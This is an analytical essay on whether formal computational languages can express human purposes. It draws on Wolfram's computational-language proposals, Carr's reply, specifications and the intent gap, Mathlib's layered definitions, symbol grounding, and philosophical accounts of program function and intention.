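# Can formal computational languages express human purposes and intentions?

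## The question and where it comes from

In a formal language, explicit rules fix both the grammar and the meaning. Logics and programming languages are formal, unlike natural languages such as English and Japanese, which developed through use. Programmers use formal languages to tell machines how to do things. It is harder to say whether people can also use them to state what they want and what they want it for. Stephen Wolfram, who founded the software company Wolfram Research and designed the Wolfram Language, argued that they can, with qualifications, in a conversation that the website Edge published on 1 March 2016.

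Wolfram (2016), in *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, described technology as a way of taking human goals and getting machines to carry them out. Machines keep getting better at carrying out goals, but somebody still has to tell them the goals in some language. He said everyday language works well for asking a phone one question but badly for anything longer and more complicated.

Wolfram's evidence came from writing exercises for a beginners' textbook on the Wolfram Language. Most took the form "write a piece of code to do X". The early ones, such as making a list of the numbers from one to ten, were easy to write. In *I Wrote a Book*, his December 2015 account of the project, Wolfram reported that by the end of the book he often found it much easier to write the code that answered an exercise than to write the exercise in English. His exercises had started to sound like a patent, in "a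 very ornate, precise, stylized English". He concluded that a computer language lets people represent sophisticated concepts cleanly and build them up progressively, and that natural language does not.

This is one author's experience with a language he designed and sells. Wolfram partly conceded the point in *How Should We Talk to AIs?*, an earlier version of the argument from November 2015, where he wondered whether he was seeing nails because he had a hammer. I think the direction of the exercise matters more than the salesmanship.

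Wolfram started with a program and tried to describe it in English. The clumsy results are good evidence that English describes programs poorly. They are weaker evidence about people who start with a wish and have no program in mind, as people giving a machine a goal usually do.

The argument also had a precedent in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written decades earlier by the computer scientist Edsger W. Dijkstra. He called formal symbols a privilege where others saw a burden. Anyone who manipulates a formal text, he argued, has to obey only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native tongue. In his account, Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and progress came with the symbolisms designed by Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. But people using a notation that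 excludes nonsense can still write a sensible statement that isn't the one they wanted.

### Wolfram's qualifications

Wolfram had in mind a language that people could read and machines could run, with knowledge of the world built in. Most programming languages, he said, exist to tell computers in detail what to do, and people don't come to understand things by reading them. Three years later, in *What We’ve Built Is a Computational Language (and That’s Very Important!)*, Wolfram (2019) settled on the name "computational language" for the language he had in mind. Code in such a language might come close to a minimal description of what someone is trying to do. He expected people to write contracts in it one day, so that a machine could work out by itself whether a contract permits a given use of a service.

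He also did not want to do away with English. In the Edge conversation, his "basic conclusion" about how to communicate goals to AIs was that "it's a mixture". Natural language evolved to describe what people typically meet in the world, and it does that well, but it is inadequate for describing the kind of thing people now build large programs to do. In the 2015 essay he conceded that English is good for naming particular things, such as "hot pink" or the moons of Pluto, and that an AI that saw what its user saw and read the user's email might accept simple goals in ordinary words.

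Wolfram also holds that computation goes on everywhere, in brains and in clouds, and that no amount of it produces a purpose. People have the purposes they have because of their biology, psychology and cultural history. Someone from a thousand years ago, he said, would find it bizarre that anyone would spend an hour walking on a treadmill. He said that there is no abstract purpose for a sufficiently clever machine to discover, and that it is hard even to say whether a given object has a purpose, since the same event can usually be explained either by its mechanism or by the ends it serves.

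This is a little hard to reconcile with the claim about clean concepts. If purposes come from a particular history, a language can convey them briefly only if it contains much of that history or its reader already knows it. Wolfram's answer is to build that knowledge into his language, which by 2015 covered cities, movies and animals. It did not yet cover people's beliefs and mental states, which he listed as work still to do, and in 2016 he was still only planning a symbolic language for everyday remarks such as "I want a piece of chocolate". His claim therefore rested mostly on experience with stating procedures and facts, and he was predicting that the same approach would work for wants.

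### Carr's reply

Nicholas Carr, a writer on technology, replied in *Will we compile?*, a post on his blog Rough Type. He accepted much of Wolfram's picture, including the view that goals are a human construct, but drew a darker conclusion. A programmer's text compiles only if the machine can translate it into instructions and run them. Carr argued that people who depend on machines to fulfil their purposes will have to put those purposes into a form that compiles, and that adopting the machine's language will "necessarily" change the purposes. Humans would still choose the goals, but only from those they could state in that language. Carr noted that poets have always struggled against the limits of language, but the language they used had evolved to express human purposes.

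Wolfram has a partial answer, because he designed his language around what people think about rather than the operations of a processor. Carr's argument also doesn't fully support the word "necessarily". It is plausible that some purposes do not fit into code, but Carr offered no evidence for his prediction that people will then give those purposes up. Someone can give the machine the part that compiles and keep the rest, which is roughly what Wolfram's mixture amounts to. Still, Wolfram expected widespread skill in code to give people new ways to think as well as new ways to express things, and it would be odd if that left their purposes unchanged.

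Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since changed the practical side of the dispute, because a user can now write prose and have the model write the code. Wolfram (2024), in *Useful to the Point of Being Revolutionary*, introduced an assistant of this kind for his own language and was delighted by how much it made of vague requests. He still held that words are good for getting started but inefficient for describing how to build from there. In February 2026, in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, he added that AIs need a computational language to reason in, since language models are broad but not precise. Both pieces announce products, so they show what he thinks but are weaker evidence that he is right.

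Carr's worry still seems to apply after this change, even though nobody has to learn the machine's language any more. Wolfram wrote that the assistant can take something vague and find the "closest formalizable construct". That is the substitution Carr feared, except that the software now makes it and the user may never notice. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes developers who state what they want in prose and accept the resulting code with little or no review. A person who had to write the code would at least have seen where it differed from what they wanted.

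### One small request

The basic terms are easiest to define with an example. Lahiri uses a natural-language request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. The request could mean keeping one copy of each number or discarding every number that occurs more than once. Suppose the person wants one copy of each.

A program is a text that a machine can carry out. For example, the Python expression `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` returns 2, 1 when `numbers` is the list 2, 1, 2.

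A specification states what a program should do and is distinct from the program itself. For this request, it might have three conditions: the result contains every number in the original list, contains no other numbers, and contains no number twice. Many different programs satisfy these conditions. One could return 2, 1 and another 1, 2, because the conditions don't specify an order. A specification can also be informal. These three conditions are in English, and a programmer could rewrite them in logic or Python for a machine to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* counts a plain-English list of requirements for a call-blocking app as a full specification.

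Purpose is what the result is for. Suppose the integers are customer numbers, and a shop wants to post one catalogue to each customer. Neither the program nor the specification contains anything about catalogues. If a clerk registered one customer under two numbers, she will get two catalogues, even though the program met its specification.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a series of levels that starts with intention, the mental act of posing the problem, and descends through the specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to the running machine. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the one below it. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, and tests can show whether the physical machine behaves as it should. Neither can verify that a specification matches someone's intention, because that would require access to the person's mental states. Lahiri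 calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". The same gap can exist between what the user means and the specification.

A formal language's syntax is the set of rules that determine which strings of symbols are well formed, and its semantics is the set of rules that give each well-formed string a meaning. If the Python expression is missing a bracket, the machine rejects it as bad syntax. The expression `list(numbers)` has correct syntax, but it copies the list without removing anything. Semantic rules define meaning only as the steps a machine takes or the output for each input. They don't determine what the shop meant by "duplicates", which depends on the shop. Carr's question of whether a text will compile is therefore only a first check, since many programs compile but do something nobody asked for.

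### Three senses of "express"

Wolfram, Dijkstra and Carr all have views on whether formal languages can express what people want, and they are not all talking about the same thing. To express a purpose may mean:

1. to pick out exactly the wanted outcomes;
2. to be short and clear enough for people to write and check;
3. to carry enough of the reason that a reader can handle cases nobody foresaw.

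Picking out the wanted outcomes has a precise definition in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a paper on translating requests into logical formulas. Let η be a request in natural language and ⟦η⟧ the set of outcomes the user intends, for instance all the acceptable pairs of input and output. Let ψ be a formula and ⟦ψ⟧ the set of outcomes it admits. Then ψ is a correct formalization of η when

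⟦ψ⟧ = ⟦η⟧.

A formula can be too loose, too strict, or both. It is too loose if it admits something outside ⟦η⟧. Without the condition that every original number must appear in the result, for example, a program could pass by always returning an empty list. A formula is too strict if it rejects something inside ⟦η⟧. If we added a condition that the result must be in ascending order, the answer 2, 1 would fail even though the shop would have accepted it.

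On this definition, a language is adequate for a request if it contains at least one correct formalization, whether or not anyone could find it or would recognize it on sight. The paper states that no machine can check the equation, because only the user knows ⟦η⟧. The definition also assumes that the user's intention already settles every case, but the shop in the example had probably never thought about a customer with two numbers.

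Wolfram's exercises bear on a separate question, which is whether people can write and check a statement. His patent-like English may well have picked out the right programs, but it failed because it was miserable to write, and presumably to read. Machine code has a similar problem. It specifies exactly what the processor will do, but hardly anyone can look at it and tell whether that is what they wanted. Anybody can write "remove duplicates" and feel they understand it, but the phrase does not determine what should happen to the list 2, 1, 2.

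An instruction can be clear without conveying the reason for it. Wolfram's visitor from a thousand years ago could exactly follow an instruction to walk on a moving belt for an hour and still not know what to do if the belt broke. Someone who knew that the point was exercise would go for a walk outside.

A language can thus succeed in one of these senses and fail in another, as the catalogue example shows. "Send each customer one catalogue" is imprecise. It leaves unclear whether a married couple counts as one customer, or what to do about a firm with four branches. But a clerk who reads it and comes across the woman with two numbers knows what to do. The three conditions on the list are far more exact, but the clerk couldn't work out from them how to handle her case. A programmer could add a fourth condition to cover it, but only after somebody had thought of it.

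## Building complex concepts out of simpler ones

Wolfram's claim that a computer language lets people build concepts up progressively relies on the old practice of naming a construction so that later definitions can use the name like any other word in the language. Symbols that the language uses without a definition are called primitives. If a reader keeps replacing each name with its definition, eventually only primitives remain.

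Arithmetic makes a good example because it needs so few primitives. Take the positive whole numbers, the signs 1, +, × and =, and the usual signs of logic: ∃ (there is), ∀ (for every), ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then). Three definitions are enough to state the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes:

- a divides b: ∃k (a × k = b)
- n is even: (1 + 1) divides n
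- p is prime: ¬(p = 1) ∧ ∀d (d divides p → (d = 1 ∨ d = p))
- Goldbach: ∀n ((n is even ∧ ¬(n = 1 + 1)) → ∃p ∃q (p is prime ∧ q is prime ∧ n = p + q))

If we leave out letters and brackets and count each defined word as one item, the last line has 17 items, compared with 46 when it is written out in primitives. The three definitions add another 18, which brings the layered version to 35, but we can reuse them in the next statement about primes. The layered version is also much easier to check. A reader can compare the definition of "p is prime" with what they know about primes, but the same signs are hard even to spot when they occur twice in the middle of a long formula.

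Reusing a definition also spreads any mistake in it. If the third line omitted the condition ¬(p = 1), then 1 would count as a prime, and the last line would state a different conjecture even though its symbols were unchanged.

### When naming saves space

The savings grow with the number of layers. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) gives ordinary numerals as the oldest example. If the only primitive is a single stroke, ten can be defined as ten strokes, a hundred as ten tens, a thousand as ten hundreds, and so on. Six such definitions, each ten symbols long, are enough to define a million, which would otherwise take a million strokes. Each layer adds only ten symbols but multiplies the number a symbol can stand for by ten.

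Names don't always help this much. Let f(s) be the largest r such that s symbols are enough to write every expression of up to r primitives. For whole numbers with names for the powers of some base b, Aksenov and colleagues prove that f(s) grows exponentially, in proportion to b^(s/(b−1)). For strings in which the order of the symbols matters, as in text or a formal proof, they show that f(s) < d·s for some constant d, even if the number of names grows as a polynomial in the length of the strings they stand for. This means that names can shorten the hardest strings only by a constant factor.

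The proof is a counting argument. An alphabet of n symbols yields nʳ strings of length r, which for large r is far more than polynomially many names can cover. A set of names can shorten strings that contain the named patterns, but it barely shortens most others. Layered definition is therefore useful in subjects where the same structures recur. Mathematics seems to be one such subject, but it is less obvious that the things people want from machines have recurring structures too.

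### Lean's library

The best evidence from mathematics comes from Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians write definitions and proofs in its formal language, and the software checks every step. Volunteers maintain a shared library, Mathlib, in which new work builds on earlier definitions and theorems.

Aksenov and colleagues analysed the October 2025 version, which had almost 464,000 elements, including definitions, lemmas and theorems. For each element they measured the length of its source text in tokens, the number of layers between it and the primitives, and the number of primitives it would contain with every reference expanded. The deepest elements are about 300 layers above the primitives. The median source text stays at roughly 50 to 120 tokens across nearly all layers, while the expanded length roughly doubles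 with each layer. The longest element, a theorem in algebraic geometry, would expand to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitives. A seven-token abbreviation from topology would expand to about 10⁴⁸ primitives.

These numbers include the expansion of proofs as well as definitions, though nobody has to unfold a theorem's proof to understand what it states. Authors also habitually split up long definitions, which helps keep the source texts short. And the library contains mathematics that people were able to do and thought worth doing. Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics is the small, compressible part of all the mathematics that could be deduced. If so, Mathlib shows how well layering works on material that people selected partly because it can be layered. It still shows that a formal language can support hundreds of layers of concepts while keeping the top layer practical to write.

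Perfectoid spaces test how far this approach can go for a single concept. Peter Scholze introduced them in 2012, and his work on them won a Fields Medal in 2018. In *Formalising perfectoid spaces*, Buzzard, Commelin and Massot (2019) set out to define them in Lean to see whether a proof assistant could handle a complicated object. Earlier landmark projects had mostly dealt with long proofs about fairly simple objects.

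Buzzard and colleagues' final definition of a perfectoid space takes up about ten lines. A perfectoid ring is a Tate ring, a type defined earlier, that meets four further conditions. A space is perfectoid if every point lies in an open region that has the same structure as Spa(A), a space constructed from a perfectoid ring A and some accompanying data. The work went into defining the terms that this definition depends on, which include topological rings, completions, valuations and sheaves. They added no axioms to Lean's logic, so all these definitions rest on the same foundations as the rest of Lean's mathematics.

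The stack contains proofs as well as abbreviations. Before Buzzard and colleagues could mention Spa(A) in a definition, they had to prove that the construction produces an object of the right type, and those proofs were most of the project. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) describes a months-long effort and thousands of lines of code. A definition in ordinary prose would have required none of this work, but a meaningless term in it could have gone unnoticed.

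Some of the layers improve on the usual presentation. Students normally learn separate definitions for the limit of a sequence, of a function at a point and of a function at infinity. Mathlib defines "tends to" once, using filters, which are collections of sets that describe what it means to be near a point or far out along a line. Each of these limits is a special case, so a theorem about "tends to" applies to all of them.

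Other layers had to be changed to suit the software. Textbooks define a metric space as a set with a distance function, then use the distance to derive a topology, which determines which functions are continuous. In Mathlib, a metric space comes with a topology already included, plus a proof that it agrees with the distance. The included topology is mathematically redundant, but it is there because Lean automatically looks up structures such as topologies, and during that lookup it treats two of them as the same only if they are equal by definition. A proof that they are equal isn't enough. Buzzard and colleagues admit that mathematicians find such tricks very counter-intuitive.

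Here people changed a concept to fit a machine's language, which is a small example of what Carr predicted. The change did no harm because the two versions of a metric space have been proved equivalent, but nobody could prove that about two versions of an everyday word.

Even in mathematics, software can't check whether a definition captures the concept its author had in mind. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes the principle of Lean as being that a theorem is correct if the code compiles and faithfully represents the problem. Lean checks only whether the code compiles. Mathematicians usually gain confidence in a definition by constructing examples and proving the theorems they expect to hold. In *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Buzzard recalls that the only perfectoid space the team constructed was the empty one, and that too many prerequisites were missing for them to attempt Scholze's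 serious theorems. The empty space is weak evidence for the definition. It has no points, so any condition that begins "every point" holds for it automatically, and it would have satisfied many wrong definitions too. A better reason to trust this definition is that people who knew the subject wrote it while consulting the literature.

### Programs that invent their own names

In Lean, people decide which concepts to name. Kevin Ellis and colleagues automated that decision in DreamCoder, a program-learning system they published in 2021. DreamCoder starts with a small set of primitive functions and a collection of tasks. It searches for short programs that solve the tasks, looks for fragments the solutions share, and adds the useful ones to the language as new functions. Then it searches again in the enlarged language.

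On tasks involving lists of numbers, the system learned to filter a list, then to find the largest number in it, then to find the nth largest. With that last function, it can sort a list in one short line that picks out the numbers in order of size. The same program written in the original primitives is several times longer, and the number of candidate programs to search grows exponentially with length. The team estimated that a brute-force search for the long version would have taken longer than the age of the universe. Adding intermediate functions to the language can therefore let a search find solutions that would be impractical to find using only the original primitives.

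Later systems built on large language models also collect functions or lemmas for reuse, but a growing collection doesn't prove that the systems build on it. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si examined two such systems for mathematics and found that the systems hardly ever reused what they had stored. Most of the improvement in performance seemed to come from correcting failed attempts and comparing several answers to the same problem.

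DreamCoder also began with tasks that had precise examples of input and output, so it could always check whether a new program worked. Anyone who wants to build up the vocabulary of daily life has no such examples to check against.

### "You should eat a banana"

In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (October 2016), Wolfram proposed a "symbolic discourse language" that would do for human affairs what the Wolfram Language did for calculations and facts. He wanted people to use it to write contracts and laws, and eventually codes of conduct for AI systems. His example was the sentence "you should eat a banana". The Wolfram Language could already represent a banana in detail, but it had no meaningful way to represent "you", "should" or "eat".

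Wolfram's method was to choose one standard meaning for each word. The English word "plus" appears in "the plus wire" and "it's a real plus", but the function Plus in his language only adds things such as numbers. Similarly, "eat" might mean the ingestion of food by a person or an animal, excluding the sense in which a function "eats" its arguments. Verbs would work like functions, with places for a subject and an object. "You" would be a variable to be replaced by a particular person. He had no general theory of which concepts to include and didn't want one. He recommended building each concept when somebody needs it and unifying similar ones later.

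The examples that work best in his essay are concepts that other people had already made precise. Chemistry defines magnesium, and the law defines the borders of New York City, which the language treats as a legal entity. No comparable authority defines "eat". The proposed definition leaves open whether a person who drinks a banana milkshake has eaten a banana, or how much of the fruit somebody may leave on the plate and still have eaten it. A contract could settle such cases in a definitions clause, as contracts often do, but this would create a new concept with the same name as the old one, and the parties would have to remember the difference.

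"Should" is harder, and it matters most for a language meant to express what people want. The sentence about the banana could be medical advice, a parent's order or the rule of a game, and not eating the banana has different consequences in each case. Wolfram sketches treatments of "eat" and "you" but offers none for "should". He comes closest when he says that the terms of a contract are mostly imperative statements, meaning that something should happen. That is a reasonable place to start for contracts, where the parties have agreed to be bound and usually know the consequences of a breach, but it doesn't help much with advice.

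Wolfram wrote that his language would "almost inevitably lose the nuance and poetry" of ordinary speech. Wolfram|Alpha, his question-answering service, gives the same answer to "hey, will you work out 2+2 for me" as to "2+2", so the difference in mood is lost. He suggested that a later version might record mood separately, on an "emotion track". He also said that he was trying to capture only "some meaning that one can then compute with", not the true meaning of a piece of natural language.

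That last concession applies to more than poetry, because a formula can have a computable meaning and still be too loose or too strict. Wolfram's solution is to have people write in the symbolic language from the start and use English only as a guide, so there is no English original for the formula to misrepresent. But they still have to check whether the formula matches what they wanted, which requires understanding the standard meanings that someone else chose for its words.

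### Earlier attempts, and what Wolfram has built

Wolfram knew that the idea had a poor record. In 1668 John Wilkins published a catalogue of more than 10,000 concepts, each with its own glyph, and translated the Lord's Prayer into these glyphs as a demonstration. Leibniz at first imagined turning concepts into numbers, so that people could test a claim by something like factoring the numbers into primes. Wolfram writes that such schemes contributed to encyclopedias and thesauruses but made basically no progress as languages.

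Wolfram singles out one modern project, Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984. Lenat's team set out to hand-code, in a logical language, the common-sense knowledge that people never bother to state, such as that a person who has died stays dead. Over the decades the collection grew to millions of statements. Cyc found some specialised commercial and government uses, but it did not become the general common-sense reasoner Lenat had hoped for. When Wolfram developed Wolfram|Alpha, he was disappointed that decades of work on representing knowledge had produced so little that was relevant.

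Cyc's record suggests that a large number of definitions won't be enough to create a discourse language, but it doesn't prove that such a language is impossible. Cyc's builders aimed at common sense in general, while Wolfram had contracts in mind, and a contract can leave out most of what people know.

Wolfram's own progress has been uneven. In *What Kind of a Thing Is the Wolfram Language?* (May 2019), he counted more than 5,600 built-in functions and millions of entities, but conceded that the language could not yet cover everything in every contract. In *Five Most Productive Years* (August 2024), he admitted that he "never quite got around" to designing the specifics of the discourse language. His example this time was "I'm going to drink a glass of orange juice". The language could represent the glass of juice and compute its nutritional content, but it still had no way to represent "I'm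 going to drink".

He reported in the same essay that he had started a serious project to design rough systems of rules for different areas of life, including one for motion, one for eating and dying, and one for human desires. Language models would handle the conversation, while the underlying symbolic language would keep the reasoning consistent.

The releases since then have concerned the older language. In February 2026 Wolfram offered it to AI companies through what he calls computation-augmented generation, which inserts computed results into a language model's text as the model produces it. According to the company's release notes, Wolfram (2026), Version 15 appeared in June and lets outside systems such as Claude and ChatGPT use the language's capabilities directly. Wolfram has not announced a discourse language in the title of any essay listed on his site between December 2025 and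 August 2026. A language model can now get exact facts about bananas from Wolfram's system but, as far as his announcements show, not a formal account of what it means that somebody should eat one.

### Where definitions stop

Even if Wolfram finished the project and defined every word, the definitions would still have to end in undefined primitives or be circular. This isn't a problem in Lean, where a proof about prime numbers needs only the rules for combining symbols and is valid whatever 1 and + refer to. But a machine that has to fetch a banana needs some connection between its symbol for a banana and the fruit.

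The logician Richard Montague showed how much a formal language can do without defining most of its words. *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1973) gives exact rules for computing the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. These rules explain why "John finds a unicorn" implies that there is a unicorn, while "John seeks a unicorn" does not. They don't require a definition of a unicorn. Montague analysed a few words with a logical role, such as "every" and "the", and left most nouns and verbs as primitives. Under such a treatment, "you should eat a banana" gets a well-defined structure, but the symbols for eating and bananas remain largely unexplained.

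More definitions alone would not solve this. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, compared the situation to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never finds out what the words refer to. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he proposed that elementary symbols get their reference from a learned ability to recognise things by their sensory features, and that other symbols can then be defined in terms of these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description and recognise one on first sight.

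In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to goals, using the example of a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. A philosopher's definition of happiness in terms of enjoyment or human potential would not be enough, because those words would need definitions too. The programmer would have to keep defining terms until the definition was written in the machine's programming language, and ultimately as operations on the contents of its memory. Bostrom thought it hopeless to write such a definition by hand, and went on to discuss ways a machine might learn values instead.

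In his 2016 essay, Wolfram lists "happiness" among the abstract nouns for which a designer could create one or more entities with a definite meaning. Later he asks how we could tell AI systems to make people happy, and notes that somebody has to choose between the mean, the median and other features of the distribution of happiness. He says the discourse language could express any of these choices, but no calculation would show which was right. He is correct that a formal language can easily express the choice, since a median is as well defined as a prime number. But each person's amount of happiness is still an undefined symbol in the formula.

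### A classifier as a primitive

Wolfram proposes a way to connect such symbols to the world that resembles Harnad's. Suppose a contract depends on whether a piece of fruit is "Fancy Grade". An expert can tell from pictures, but the rule is hard to write down. So the parties collect many examples graded by experts, train a neural network on them, and agree on a clause of the form "if the machine learning system says X then do Y". The network is then a primitive of the contract's language, and other definitions can use it without specifying how it works. For instance, an acceptable crate can be defined as one in which every piece is Fancy Grade.

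He expects most contracts to work this way. A clause such as "X will personally do Y" would have a clear meaning in the symbolic language, and people could work out what follows from it. Whether X did Y in person is a separate question, and cameras or a record of keystrokes might provide evidence. A trained system would weigh that evidence and turn it into a symbolic statement that the contract can use.

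Defining ripeness with a neural network answers the objection that definitions never connect to the world, because the network takes in pictures of actual fruit and nobody has to define ripeness in terms of memory registers. But the parties to the contract can no longer read the definition. Wolfram acknowledges that people normally expect to be able to examine everything in a contract, and that they have to give up this expectation for a network with millions of numerical weights. This concession is awkward for him because he recommends computational language on the grounds that people can read it.

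He replies that nobody can read a human expert's thought processes either, and that a network is faster, gives repeatable answers, and lets people test it systematically for biases they suspect. These are fair points when comparing two graders. But an expert can be wrong about a piece of fruit by a standard that everyone shares, and the parties can argue with her about it. If the contract makes the network's verdict final, a bruised apple that the network passes is Fancy Grade under the contract. The parties can avoid this by treating the verdict as evidence and allowing appeals, but then "Fancy Grade" keeps its ordinary meaning and the network has not defined it.

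Wolfram notes that repeatability also has a drawback, because somebody who can query the network as often as they like can use machine learning to find the cases where it fails. He compares the result to computer security, where people keep finding and patching holes, and suggests consulting several independent networks at once. That makes cheating harder but doesn't make the definition any easier to read.

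Errors in a learned primitive also accumulate, unlike in Lean, where a correct Mathlib definition is still correct after 300 layers. Suppose the fruit network is right 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent. In a crate of 100 pieces, the chance that it misgrades at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A contract about a shipment of crates uses the network's verdict thousands of times. Layered definitions are efficient because they reuse low-level concepts, but each reuse gives an approximate concept another chance to fail.

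Fruit is also a favourable case because experts mostly agree about the grades. This provides reliable examples for training the network, and the parties can check it against new ones. To train a classifier for happiness, somebody would first have to label examples of happy and unhappy people, probably by their faces or by what they say about themselves. The network could learn to reproduce those labels very accurately even if they were wrong about who is happy. The people who chose the labels would already have had to decide what counts as happiness, which is the question the definition was supposed to answer.

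## Why a program does not show what it is for

A program may give no hint of why anyone wanted it, even when every word in it has an exact definition. Carr worried that some purposes would not fit into code. A stronger objection to Wolfram is that no purpose does, because code describes a mechanism, not why people asked for it. Judging this objection requires knowing what a program formally means and how much a reader can infer from the rest of the text.

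### What a program means to a machine

Here is a very short Python function:

`def f(x): return 1.2 * x`

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard ways to give such a text a meaning. An operational semantics describes what an abstract machine does when it runs the program. Its rules have the form

⟨P, s⟩ ⇓ s′

which means that program P, started in state s, finishes in state s′. A state is a record of the value each variable holds. A denotational semantics assigns the program a mathematical function from starting states to finishing states. That function may be partial, since some programs never finish.

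For f, the mathematical function takes each number x to 1.2x. A programmer could also have written `x + x / 5`, which in exact arithmetic gives the same results by different steps. A semantics that records every step distinguishes the two programs, but one that records only results does not.

Suppose that a British shop uses f to add 20 percent value added tax to its prices. A wholesaler uses it to add a profit margin to the cost of its goods, and an engineer uses it as a safety factor, so that a beam can carry a fifth more than the expected load. The steps and results are the same for all three, so f has the same formal meaning in each case, however detailed the semantics. But each user would have different reasons to change the function, and nobody could tell from f which reasons apply. If Parliament raises the tax to 21 percent, only the shop has to edit its function. If rival wholesalers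 cut their prices, only the wholesaler has a reason to edit its own.

People have to interpret a mechanism even to say what it computes. Suppose an electronic gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If a low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. The circuit doesn't determine which voltage stands for "true", so people have to decide.

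### What makes something a bug

On an ordinary computer f(3) returns 3.5999999999999996, because binary arithmetic can only approximate 1.2. The engineer would never notice, but a shop that drops everything after the second decimal place would charge 3.59 and lose a penny. The code is the same in both cases, so if it has a bug in the shop but not in the engineer's office, the bug can't be a property of the code alone.

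Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science and co-author of the Encyclopedia's entry, builds this point into his definition of a specification. A text becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over something else. A description of a program and a specification for it may contain exactly the same information, but people treat them differently. They correct a description if it disagrees with the program, whereas they correct the program if it disagrees with the specification.

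In the Encyclopedia's series of levels, a program sets the standard for the machine that runs it, but it can't set the standard for itself, because it would always meet that standard.

Readers cannot tell from the code alone whether a crash or an endless loop is a bug. Either is good evidence of one, but only to a reader who knows that hardly anyone wants programs to behave that way. There are exceptions, since an operating system ought to keep looping until somebody switches it off, and engineers write programs that crash on purpose to test whether a larger system recovers.

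One could also resist the argument by saying that a thing's function is what it can physically do, as the heart's function of pumping blood depends on its ability to contract. A reader could then get a program's function from its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia tests this theory on its example of an app that blocks calls from call centres. If the app began to block calls from the owner's friends, this would be a new function under the theory rather than a fault. The theory also provides no way to distinguish what a phone is for from side effects, such as getting warm during a long call. The rival theory, that a function is whatever the designer or user intends, handles both cases, but it is hard to explain on this theory how a thought in someone's head gives a piece of software its function. Turner wants to combine the two theories.

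William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, rejects the idea that programs must have purposes. In *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* (2019), a reply to Turner, he argued that neither people nor machines need to understand what they are computing. A machine can add two numbers without knowing that it is adding, though knowing this may help a person reading the code. The philosopher Peter Suber, by contrast, had argued that nobody could assess whether a program is correct without considering goals.

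These positions conflict less than they seem to. Rapaport is right that a machine needs no purpose to run f, and Suber is right that a person needs one to judge whether f is the right program. Both views imply that the code alone does not show its purpose.

### What the programmers know

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur reached a similar conclusion from practice. In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the part of the world it serves. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of knowing how to do something and being able to explain and defend it. Programmers who have the theory can explain why each part of the program is as it is and see how to change the program when somebody wants something new.

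Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text, extensive documentation and advice from the first group, but it repeatedly proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the design and would have spoiled its simplicity. The first group spotted these problems at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the structure. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without this guidance, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless. Naur concluded that nobody can fully recover a program's theory from its text and documentation.

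This is one anecdote, and better documentation might have changed the outcome. It also counts against prose as much as code, because the second group had plenty of prose to read. They lacked long experience of the problem, which the first group had not managed to write down in any language.

### Judging purpose from the outside

Naur's second group could ask the authors, but Wolfram considered cases in which there is nobody to ask, such as a strange radio signal from space. A ball rolling downhill can be explained by mechanism, because gravity pulls on it at each moment, or by purpose, because its whole path minimises a certain quantity, as though it were aiming at something. Wolfram suggested a possible test for choosing between the two kinds of explanation, in which a thing was built for a purpose if it has nothing more than that purpose requires. An ornate fork fails this test for eating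 because of its ornament, though the ornament may have a purpose of its own.

Wolfram added that nearly all existing technology fails this test. A computer's processor is far from the simplest device that could do its job, because engineers developed it from earlier designs and kept many of their features. The test therefore excludes things that people clearly made for a purpose, and it also seems to include things that nobody made for one, like the path of the ball.

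The function f is about as short as a program can be for adding 20 percent as a tax, a margin or a safety factor. Even a perfect score on the test would therefore not show which of these purposes its author had in mind.

Wolfram thinks that, in practice, people recognise purposes from their knowledge of history. When a lump from an ancient shipwreck, now known as the Antikythera mechanism, broke open and exposed its cogs, people knew that somebody had made it for a purpose, because cogs are a product of human engineering. Without such knowledge, people can suspect a purpose where there is none. The regular pulses of the first pulsars made astronomers wonder whether they came from a beacon, but their source was rotating neutron stars. People can also miss a real purpose, since some mobile phone signals look like random noise even though engineers designed them that way to avoid interference.

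Wolfram's company sometimes finds programs by searching through as many as a trillion candidates for one that does something useful, and it has found random number generators this way. Nobody wrote those programs to generate random numbers, so they acquired that purpose when someone picked them out and used them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how people make such judgements. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires. Someone playing against a chess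 program can't follow its millions of calculations, but can often guess its next move by assuming it wants to win.

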